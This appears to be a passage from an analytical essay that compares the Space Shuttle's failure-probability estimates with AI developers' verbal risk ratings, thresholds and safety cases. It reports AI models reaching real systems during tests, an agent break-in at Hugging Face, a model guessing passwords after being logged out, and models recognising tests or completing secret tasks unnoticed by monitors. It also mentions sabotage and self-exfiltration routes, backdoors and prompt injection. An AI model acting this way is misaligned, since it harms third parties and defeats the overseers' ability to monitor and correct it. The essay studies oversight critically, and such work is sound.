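| Hydro-mechanical devices | 6 times |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 10 times |

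Delta did well because its designers started from the Thor rocket, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The Soviet rockets came out of a rushed programme in the early Cold War.

The range for reactors comes from the choice of period. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. There have been three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The factor of ten comes from counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the three accidents. Ending the period soon after an accident usually makes the rate look high. Even the factor of four rests on only three events, although the chance of three or more would have been about 4% if the prediction had been right.

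The 2011 assessment uses these cases to derive a rule for new systems. Analysts should calculate the known risk and then add a margin for what they have missed. If a system uses new technology and is built under time pressure by an organisation that gives cost or schedule the same priority as safety, the margin is four times the known risk, which makes the total risk five times the known risk. If the same organisation puts safety first, the margin falls to twice the known risk. This second value is a judgement about how the Shuttle would have performed under different management, since it never flew under those conditions.

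### Comparing the estimates with the losses

If each of the first 25 flights had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, NASA would have lost 2.5 Shuttles on average by January 1986. It lost one, and the chance of losing one or none at that rate is about 27%, so the estimate could be right if NASA was a little lucky.

Matsumura and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that the estimate is probably conservative, meaning too high. They calculate that a risk of 1 in 10.4 would have given a 91% chance of an accident before the 25th flight. But this leaves out the 25th flight itself, which failed and is the strongest evidence for a high risk. Counting all 25 flights makes the record look much less surprising.

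The whole programme is a harder test of Hamlin's estimates. If the risk stayed constant from each flight in her list until the next, they add up to 5.3 expected losses in 135 flights, compared with the two that happened. If the estimates were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would be about 10%. This is not low enough to reject them, but there were fewer losses than expected both before Challenger and after it.

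In their 2009 paper, Hamlin and colleagues found that their model agreed well with the flight record. The model put the risk at 1 in 85, and the Shuttle had lost two vehicles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. But the 1 in 85 described the improved Shuttle of 2009, while both losses involved earlier versions. The record should be compared with the average risk of all those earlier flights, which was about 1 in 25 on the 2011 estimates. The 2011 study therefore fits the record less well than the 2009 paper suggested.

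If every estimate were 2.6 times too high, the expected number of losses would be two and the early risk would be about 1 in 26, close to the observed rate of one loss in 25 flights. Two accidents are too few to show whether the estimates were too high, because they are compatible with any expected number of losses from about 0.2 to 7. An early risk of 1 in 10 is therefore plausible, though at the high end.

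### Hindsight in the model

Analysts who build a risk model after an accident will include that accident's cause and give it a substantial probability. The 1 in 25 for the boosters looks like an example, since it matches the record through Challenger's loss, one failure in 25 flights. If an engine had destroyed Challenger instead, analysts would presumably have given the engines a much higher early risk and might have treated the O-rings as a minor problem.

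The objection has some merit, since it could explain why the estimates imply more losses than occurred. But the same hindsight can also make the total too low, because the model's probabilities may still be too small for dangers that never destroyed a Shuttle. The model alone is not enough to determine which error is larger.

The table below shows how much the 1 in 10 estimate depends on the two causes that the accidents revealed. Only those two change, and the rest of the ten largest risks stay the same.

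| Assumption for Challenger's last flight | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Hamlin's estimates | 1 in 10 |
| Booster risk of 1 in 35, from the Teledyne study | 1 in 11 |
| Debris risk of 1 in 130, as in 2002 | 1 in 16 |
| Both changes | 1 in 20 |
| No risk at all from boosters or debris | 1 in 71 |

The booster figure has little effect on the total, because an estimate from before the accident gives almost the same result. The 1 in 22 for debris has a larger effect and is easier to doubt, since no early flight was lost to debris. (At 1 in 22, the chance of getting through the first 27 flights without such a loss is 28%.) The last row excludes both accident causes, and the remaining risk is still higher than the working engineers' 1 in 100. Most of that risk comes from meteoroids and the main engines, neither of which ever destroyed a Shuttle.

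There is also physical evidence that the early boosters were worse. Johnson's list of gas-sealing problems includes 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger's last one, and four of the 55 flights from the return to flight until 1996. The redesign clearly improved the boosters, whatever the exact probability of failure had been.

The inputs to a model of this size can also be revised for more ordinary reasons. In their 2009 update, Hamlin and colleagues replaced the failure probabilities for a cracked turbine wheel in the orbiter's power units after finding them unsubstantiated. The new values put that sequence among the ten largest risks, though the team expected it to drop out again once they allowed for inspections. An estimate of 1 in 10 for a flight in 1986 should have a range at least as wide as that of the 2009 estimate for the then-current vehicle, which ran from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123.

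### "No way to know at the time"

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, told *Florida Today* that after 30 years of flights, NASA understood what the real risk had been, "but there was no way to know at the time."

He was right in the case of the 1 in 10 figure. Nearly half of it comes from debris, and nobody in the early 1980s had put the chance of losing a Shuttle to debris near 1 in 22. Even the thorough assessment that Benjamin and colleagues imagine would have missed a debris risk that high.

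Nobody knew about some of the dangers at the time. In September 1981 the crew of the second flight were simulating an emergency landing in Spain when all four of the simulator's main flight computers froze. The error that caused this had been in the software on the first mission. Orr, who worked on the software, also describes an error that programmers found in March 1986, after it had flown on 24 missions. In certain aborts it would have cut off the fuel to the orbiter's steering jets, and switching to the backup computer would not have helped. At the time of Challenger's last flight, the software contained more than 300 undiscovered errors. But most of them could not have destroyed a Shuttle, and the model's estimate of the software risk on that flight is only 1 in 950.

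For the boosters, however, Ullian and the Teledyne analysts had counted past rocket failures and arrived at figures thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000 per flight or per booster. NASA could also have commissioned a full risk assessment, which would have produced something like 1 in 50, or about one Shuttle lost every two years at the planned 24 flights a year. According to IEEE Spectrum, NASA had decided not to make such calculations, so its ignorance of the risk was partly a result of its own policy.

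Warnings look clearer in hindsight. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* (1988) disputed the idea that Challenger had been doomed while earlier flights had been safe. Many things had nearly gone wrong on the successful flights, and some of the problems people feared on Challenger's last launch, such as the engines drawing in ice, never happened.

But NASA had singled out the O-rings well before that launch. In July 1985 it ordered metal forgings for new booster segments with a capture feature, an extra lip of metal to limit the joint's movement. According to NASA (2021), the August briefing at headquarters recommended making changes "as soon as possible" to stop the joint from opening. The Shuttle flew five more times with the old joint before Challenger's last launch.

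## How AI developers assess and state the risk of their own systems

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own judgements of how dangerous those models are. They usually describe the risk in words such as "low", or state whether a model has crossed a threshold. Like NASA before Challenger, they rarely calculate the probability of a disaster.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its risk assessments in unusual detail. It releases a system card with each new model, reporting its tests and its view of the risk. It has also published two Risk Reports, in February and August 2026, which cover all its models together. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes system cards too, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called that model's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's.

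### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a description, written in advance by the developer, of something a dangerous model could do. The developer promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Anthropic applied three such thresholds in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, 2026.

| Threshold | A model crosses it if | Decision on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Treated as crossed |
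| New chemical and biological weapons | It could stand in for the few experts whose skills are now the main barrier | Not crossed |
| Automated AI research | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI is dramatically speeding up progress | Not crossed |

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as though it had crossed the first threshold, without trying to settle whether it had, and applied the matching safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous conversations. With those in place, it called the remaining risk "low but still not negligible".

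The decision on new weapons was harder. Opus 5 did about as well on automated biology tests as Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model in biology. In one test, its average score for designing RNA sequences beat at least three quarters of the 57 people who had tried the same task. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker model, partly because of a trial in which each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another.

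Three runs are little evidence for this kind of decision. Anthropic also held no trials with human experts, because it did not expect Opus 5 to surpass Mythos 5.

Anthropic did hold such trials for Mythos 5.1, one of two versions of a stronger model it released in September. According to the *System Card* (2026) for both Mythos 5.1 and the other version, Fable 5.1, five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists'. This is close to the threshold's description of a model making up for scarce expertise. Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was still below the threshold, because it had few new ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

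Anthropic used to rely on a set of AI research tasks that a model would have to pass if it were close to replacing researchers. Opus 5 beat the level set for top human performance on all but two, so the results no longer show whether a model is close. Anthropic now decides mostly from the experience of its staff, who used the model every day and found it far from able to replace their senior colleagues. Outsiders can't check these impressions, though they could in principle have repeated the old tests. Anthropic also considers whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress, but it publishes only some of the measurements for competitive reasons.

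Developers can also rewrite their thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the threshold definition for new weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help. He expects developers to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on a model that is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold.

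Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. As with Anthropic's first threshold, this was a precautionary decision, and it doesn't show how likely OpenAI thought a disaster was.

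### Safety cases

Developers use thresholds to sort models by what they can do. They have also started writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular purpose despite its capabilities.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early assessment by an AI developer of the risk from its own models. It examined, one at a time, nine routes by which Anthropic's models, acting on their own, might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman (2025) recounted in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on hundreds of people.

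The three standard arguments that a model is safe are that it can't do the harm, that it has no tendency to do it, and that monitoring and other controls can stop it. Bowman found this division inadequate for current models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. The first argument largely no longer holds, so a safety case has to combine partial evidence for the other two.

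The list of routes is a weak point, because a safety case can only cover dangers that somebody thought of. Anthropic's August report lists eight routes, such as a model sabotaging safety research, hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copying itself onto outside computers. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had these eight in mind when it built its defences, so showing that the defences work against them is poor evidence that they would work against a danger Anthropic did not foresee.

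### Ratings of alignment risk

Anthropic defines alignment risk as the danger from a model's own misaligned actions, roughly those a well-informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. For a year, Anthropic has rated this risk in words.

| Date | Models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
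| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | All models as of July 15 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The rating is too coarse to show some changes in risk. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen with Mythos Preview and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, but the label stayed at "very low". The difference between neighbouring labels is also easy to overlook. The summary of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the document.

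In July, Anthropic applied the label "very low" only to the risk of significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions by its models "substantially enabled". Deliberate misuse by people falls under other headings, and honest mistakes and careless code don't count. The rating has no time period or unit, such as a year or a flight, and the card doesn't attach a probability to it. By contrast, the card gives Opus 5's score on an index of general capability as 162.1, with a 95% range from 158.0 to 167.3.

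Anthropic based the July rating largely on a comparison with Fable 5. It reasoned that Opus 5 should be no riskier because it was no more capable overall and its alignment looked no worse. Anthropic had in turn based its rating of Fable 5 on the April assessment of Mythos Preview. If that assessment was too optimistic, the later ratings contain the same error.

The card does contain some new evidence:

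- Opus 5 did better than any earlier Claude model on an automated audit of its behaviour.
- In tests of whether a model can carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview.
- Monitoring inside the company found it trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. In one case, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

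Anthropic was not very concerned about the last of these because the model seemed to be trying to finish its user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. A rate of 0.01% is reassuring for one conversation but less so for a system in constant use, since a million completions would include 100 such attempts. Opus 5 also showed signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative, though Anthropic thought this recognition was unlikely to have changed the result.

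### Tests that reached real systems

Six days after publishing that card, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission three times during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a mistake in the set-up of a test environment run by another company. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they were supposed to have no internet access, but they were connected to the open internet. The safeguards that normally limit hacking were off, as is usual in such tests.

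Anthropic did not notice the incidents at the time. It found them in a large review of past tests, which it began because of events at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access. He sees this as a serious problem for Anthropic's safety case, which assumes that the company would notice if its models misbehaved.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had believed that the agents were isolated from one another and from the outside world. Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

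In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. A configuration mistake can't explain this case, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The limits on what the model would do with that access failed.

An outside tester also found Mythos 5.1 using a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't meant to see, which Anthropic rated low in severity. A victim, a government institute, a testing partner and a retrospective search each uncovered one of these events, and the developer's routine monitoring uncovered none. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress have since asked Anthropic when staff must report an incident to the company's leaders, the people affected and the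 government.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14 and raised its rating of alignment risk to "low", citing the incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the company added that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier, lower rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

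The report has an explicit argument behind the rating, which Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. For each kind of misalignment, it breaks this into three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm to expect if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

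Anthropic's assessment has the form of a probabilistic risk assessment, but it describes the factors in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic considers dangerous misalignment across a wide range of situations "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if such misalignment did exist.

Words like "low" can't be multiplied, and people read them differently. Suppose a developer describes both the chance of misalignment and the chance of safeguards failing as "low". One reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 10, and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000. The first will put the chance of unprevented harm at 1 in 100 and the second at 1 in a million, and neither could tell from the argument that they disagreed.

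Nearly all of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models are poor at hiding what they do. If so, the lack of any sign of dangerous misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. Otherwise it is weak evidence, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail too. The evidence for the claim comes mostly from tests, and a model that was good at hiding what it does might also hide that ability during tests.

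The claim has since become a little weaker. Anthropic found in September that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret tasks unnoticed. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, but kept the rating at "low".

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and thinks Anthropic's own argument required it. The overall risk includes the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model, which Anthropic rates as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could never have been "very low".

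The Next Web's description of the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence is doubtful, because the incidents were new evidence about how well Anthropic could see what its models were doing. Becoming less sure that a risk is tiny is also a reason to raise the estimate. In an invented example, someone is 99% sure that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. Their overall estimate should be about 1 in 9,100. If their confidence falls from 99% to 90%, the estimate rises to about 1 in 990, although they still think 1 in 100,000 is most likely.

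*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse in August, though it didn't rise above "low". The earlier rating had assumed safeguards that weren't fully in place. Anthropic had discovered that one set of filters had been missing for eleven months. The Next Web puts the number of contractors' conversations affected at 133 million.

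Filters can fail even when they are switched on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found in a November update that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. That is about a 7% chance per attempt, if the attempts are independent. Developers can measure frequencies like this because attacks are easy to repeat, but they can't measure the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe in the same way.

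### What outsiders have checked

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has examined Anthropic's reasoning most closely. It reviewed the 2025 pilot report, including passages that the public version leaves out. It then reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), where Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophe to be very low.

METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk, and its earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all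 of it.

From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR gave Anthropic a chance to revise the report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A rating can therefore be right while the published case for it is weak, and a reader who sees only the rating can't tell how strong that case is.

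Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the August report when it came out. A trust that helps oversee the company can request an external review but hadn't done so, according to Mowshowitz. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its "low" rating for automated research. METR also agreed to investigate the three security incidents. Anthropic promised METR access to staff, who may share confidential information, and to records from beyond the period of the incidents.

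The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5's hacking skills on simulated networks and also examined its alignment, and Anthropic included the results in the model's card. These tests check some of the evidence that goes into a rating, but they don't assess the rating itself.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

People who work on AI have been more willing than their companies to give numerical estimates of its risk. The estimates below all predate the 2026 models and incidents.

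Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his estimate at a conference in Washington, and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave his at one in Saudi Arabia. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, gave his to The New York Times. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey, which reached 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals.

| Who | When | Event | Probability |
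|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Musk | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10% to 20% |
| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | 70% |
| Surveyed researchers | Late 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Surveyed researchers, asked a different question | Late 2023 | The same outcome, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% (median) |

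The two survey results are hard to reconcile. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but groups this large should give similar answers unless the wording strongly affects them. The survey is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than that its probability is 5% or 10%.

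These numbers are not based on a published calculation. Amodei and Musk were also vague about what event they meant, and things could go very badly without anyone dying.

Amodei's 25% and his company's rating of "low" are consistent because they cover different risks. His estimate is for a future catastrophe from AI as a whole, including models that don't exist yet, other companies' models and harm that people cause with them. The rating is for misaligned actions by Anthropic's current models. Amodei's number therefore can't be used to work out what "low" means, and Anthropic hasn't published a probability for the risk it rated.

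## Where the Shuttle comparison fits AI developers and where it does not

Most people who compare AI developers with NASA have in mind how NASA got used to damaged O-rings, rather than its estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes this comparison in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He is worried about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now that companies let them take actions such as running code. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads them may follow them. Although researchers keep demonstrating these attacks, companies are relaxing human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks these companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

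The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm. An interviewer for Lenny's Newsletter asked him about his prediction of a "Challenger disaster" for AI. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he notices this habit in himself. He has begun to leave an AI coding tool's work unchecked because it does simple jobs correctly so often, and each unchecked success makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

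Other writers compare the organisations. A former spacecraft test engineer, writing on the OECD's website in *Reflections on safety* (2024), applies Feynman's appendix to AI developers, who, like NASA, are in a hurry and don't fully understand how their product works. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026) applies the idea of normalization of deviance to Anthropic's own documents. Lee Pike, in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025), points out that NASA changed its approach to risk only after a disaster, and that AI has not yet had one on that scale.

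### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The term refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who later described how some of the scientists building the atomic bomb during the Second World War had weighed the risk that it might ignite the atmosphere. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, which gives his own estimate as 90%. He hopes that if several companies agree on a calculation, it will create political pressure to act on the result.

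Accounts of Compton's number differ. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that he approved the bomb test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer quotes a different version in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. In that version, Compton would have left the project if the probability had been higher than three in one million. The second number is about nine times the first, and it is a limit on acceptable risk rather than an estimate of the actual risk. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, did not separate the two when he called 1 in 100,000 both the Shuttle's risk and its design objective.

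In either version, the bomb's designers understood the physics well enough to do a calculation. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI more capable than people would behave, so a Compton constant for AI would have to come mostly from judgement, as the Shuttle estimate of 1 in 100,000 did. Agreement between companies' estimates would provide little extra evidence if they all started from the same assumptions.

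### Words in place of a probability

NASA's Johnson center got its failure probability of 1 in 100,000 by looking up the word "remote" in a table. AI developers call a risk "low" or "very low" without converting the words to a number. This avoids false precision but makes the claim very hard to refute, because nobody can say what record would rule out "very low". By contrast, the loss of one Shuttle almost ruled out 1 in 100,000.

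*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025), also published by MIRI, reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five included a process for estimating probabilities or stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. The paper argues that developers should publish a number even if it is a guess, and cites NASA, which once refused to do this, as an example of good practice. Developers have since revised some of these frameworks, but Anthropic still rates the risk in words.

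A guessed number can also mislead, as NASA's did. Reliability engineers reduce that danger by rounding the probability to the nearest power of ten and stating a period, usually a year. A developer could express its ratings this way without claiming to know more than it does.

### What a low rating is worth to the company

NASA needed a low failure estimate to sell the Shuttle as routine transport and to get Galileo approved. Collman and his co-authors think AI developers are under similar pressure, because an honest estimate would scare off investors and make governments ask whether the companies should exist. In both cases, the pressure shows that a low estimate is useful, but not that anyone reports a lower risk than they believe. One difference is that Anthropic raised its risk rating in August 2026, whereas NASA was still defending 1 in 100,000 five weeks after losing Challenger.

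Being honest about risk may also harm developers less than they fear, since NASA launched Galileo even after accepting a 1 in 78 risk of losing the Shuttle. But NASA's analysts thought the plutonium on board posed little danger to the public, and a developer couldn't say that about a catastrophe that kills millions.

Some AI leaders have been far more pessimistic in public than NASA's managers were. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has put the risk of a very bad outcome at 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts such executives with inventors who deluded themselves, like Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Feynman wondered whether NASA's managers believed their own low figure, whereas the AI case raises the question of why people keep building something they believe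 is so risky.

But those high figures are for AI in general. A chief executive can call the whole field dangerous with little harm to the company, and doing so even implies that the technology is powerful. Saying the same about a model the company is about to sell would hurt its business, and the comparison with NASA still holds for statements of that kind.

### Uneventful use as evidence of safety

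How much a safe record proves depends on whether the danger was present. Hot gas pressed on the Shuttle's joints on every flight, so each safe flight was at least a weak test of them. A company whose AI has read 10,000 emails without incident has learned almost nothing about prompt injection if none of them contained an attack. Rehberger also describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that starts on certain days, so the model would look safe until then. In both cases, a safe record is even weaker evidence than NASA's 24 flights.

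Willison has better grounds for trusting his coding tool. By the rule of three, 300 correct jobs in a row would put the upper bound on its error rate at 1%. But this assumes he would have noticed any mistakes, which is no longer true once he stops checking the tool's work.

Anthropic bases its ratings on much more than uneventful use, but it rated Claude Opus 5 largely by comparison with the previous model, Fable 5. NASA's booster manager similarly judged new O-ring damage by past experience. A series of such comparisons can miss a large total increase in risk. If each model is 20% riskier than the last, and assessors can't detect a difference that small, the risk is about six times as high after ten models.

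*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* gives two examples of what its writer considers normalization of deviance at Anthropic. In the first, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing the model. The company called this a potential risk that it was "actively monitoring". This shows that Anthropic accepted a known risk once, but it doesn't show that its standards gradually changed.

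The second example fits better. According to the post, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define a level of safeguards called ASL-4 before it trained models that needed the level below. One of its models reached the lower level in May 2025, and ASL-4 was still undefined in April 2026. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training.

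The Shuttle comparison fits the responses to the security incidents of 2026 less well. NASA did not discuss the first eroded O-ring at its next readiness review, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its rating. However, a break-in at another company is much harder to overlook than an eroded O-ring in one's own booster.

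### Who can demand a number

NASA produced a probability for Galileo because the government's safety review required one. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly chosen their own reviewers. For example, METR could read the confidential parts of Anthropic's 2025 report because Anthropic gave it access.

The European Union's AI Act requires evaluation. But according to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, the Act does not specify what an evaluation must involve, and an accompanying code recommends giving external testers at least 20 business days. The post proposes at least 60, along with an independent body that could halt a release.

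A compulsory review doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The Galileo panel settled on 1 in 1,000 for a booster failure, which was probably much too low. But the review made NASA write down its reasoning, so outsiders could later see that NASA had taken its own figure from a table that converted words into probabilities.

*Reflections on safety* recommends a different model, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. The USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified, partly because of schedule pressure. SUBSAFE's inspectors know exactly what they must prevent, which is water getting in, but AI developers can't yet write a complete list of what their models must not do.

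### What would count as a trial

Analysts of the Shuttle's boosters could count the failures of earlier rockets, but AI developers have no past AI catastrophes to count. Pike lists smaller harms, including the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in 2018 and a child's suicide in which a chatbot was implicated. These harms are little help in estimating how often people would lose control of a much more capable system.

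It is also unclear what an AI developer should count as a trial. If each conversation is a trial, then by the rule of three, a billion conversations without a catastrophe put the upper bound on the catastrophe rate at three per billion. At that rate, the next billion conversations would bring three catastrophes on average. Whatever the unit, a clean record can't rule out a catastrophe in the next period of the same length.

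Conversations with the same model aren't independent either, because every copy has the same flaws. Rehberger expects attacks to spread easily between products because so many products rely on a few similar models. After losing Challenger, NASA still had three orbiters and time to fix the boosters, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause failures in thousands of places on the same day.

Counting models instead of conversations avoids that problem but leaves very few trials. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of 14% for the next one, and that bound would hold only if the next model was no more dangerous than the earlier ones. The Shuttle changed too, but NASA flew the same basic booster joint for almost five years, whereas Anthropic rated eight new models in the first nine months of 2026. Companies usually release a new model because it can do more than the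 previous one, so the record of earlier models is a poor guide to the new model's risk.

Self-driving cars are much easier to assess because crashes happen often enough to count and realistic traffic simulations can supply more trials. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes measuring risk through figures such as annual crash rates, which regulators and companies already monitor.

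### A model that recognises a test

A language model, unlike an O-ring, may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of them. A thousand clean results would then give only about as much evidence about its behaviour outside tests as a hundred results from tests it did not recognise, and they would give none if it recognised every test.

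Trying to fix a model's bad behaviour can make its failures harder to detect. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare, which a driver discovers only in an emergency. If a developer trains a model until it passes tests for deception, the model may become honest, or it may learn to deceive without getting caught, in which case the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

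NASA had a milder version of this problem with its leak test, because putty could hide a leaking O-ring. Putty can't learn from a test, so engineers could work out how it distorted the results and allow for that.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Astronauts volunteer for dangerous work. According to the MIRI engineer, NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%, and everyone involved knows the risks. Challenger's crew may not have known how much risk they were accepting, because the official figures in 1986 were far below the real risk, but they did choose to fly.

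Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The passenger can refuse, but most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have had no such choice.

Galileo is a closer comparison here than Challenger because the people who might have inhaled its plutonium hadn't agreed to the risk. The government demanded a probability estimate partly to protect them. By that precedent, AI developers should have to justify their estimates more thoroughly than an agency that endangers only volunteers.

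AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* discusses who should decide whether such a project goes ahead, and how much risk they should accept. Even Compton's limit of three in a million is equivalent to 24,000 deaths on average for a danger that could kill all of today's 8 billion people.

### Apollo and the case against numbers

The Apollo estimate shows that a calculated risk can also be much too high, because caution about each part compounded across the whole mission. Arguments about AI catastrophe can go wrong in the same way, since many of them require several things to happen in sequence. If there are five steps and each has a 60% chance, the total is 8%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. Slightly raising every step's probability out of caution, or lowering it out of optimism, therefore changes the total a lot.

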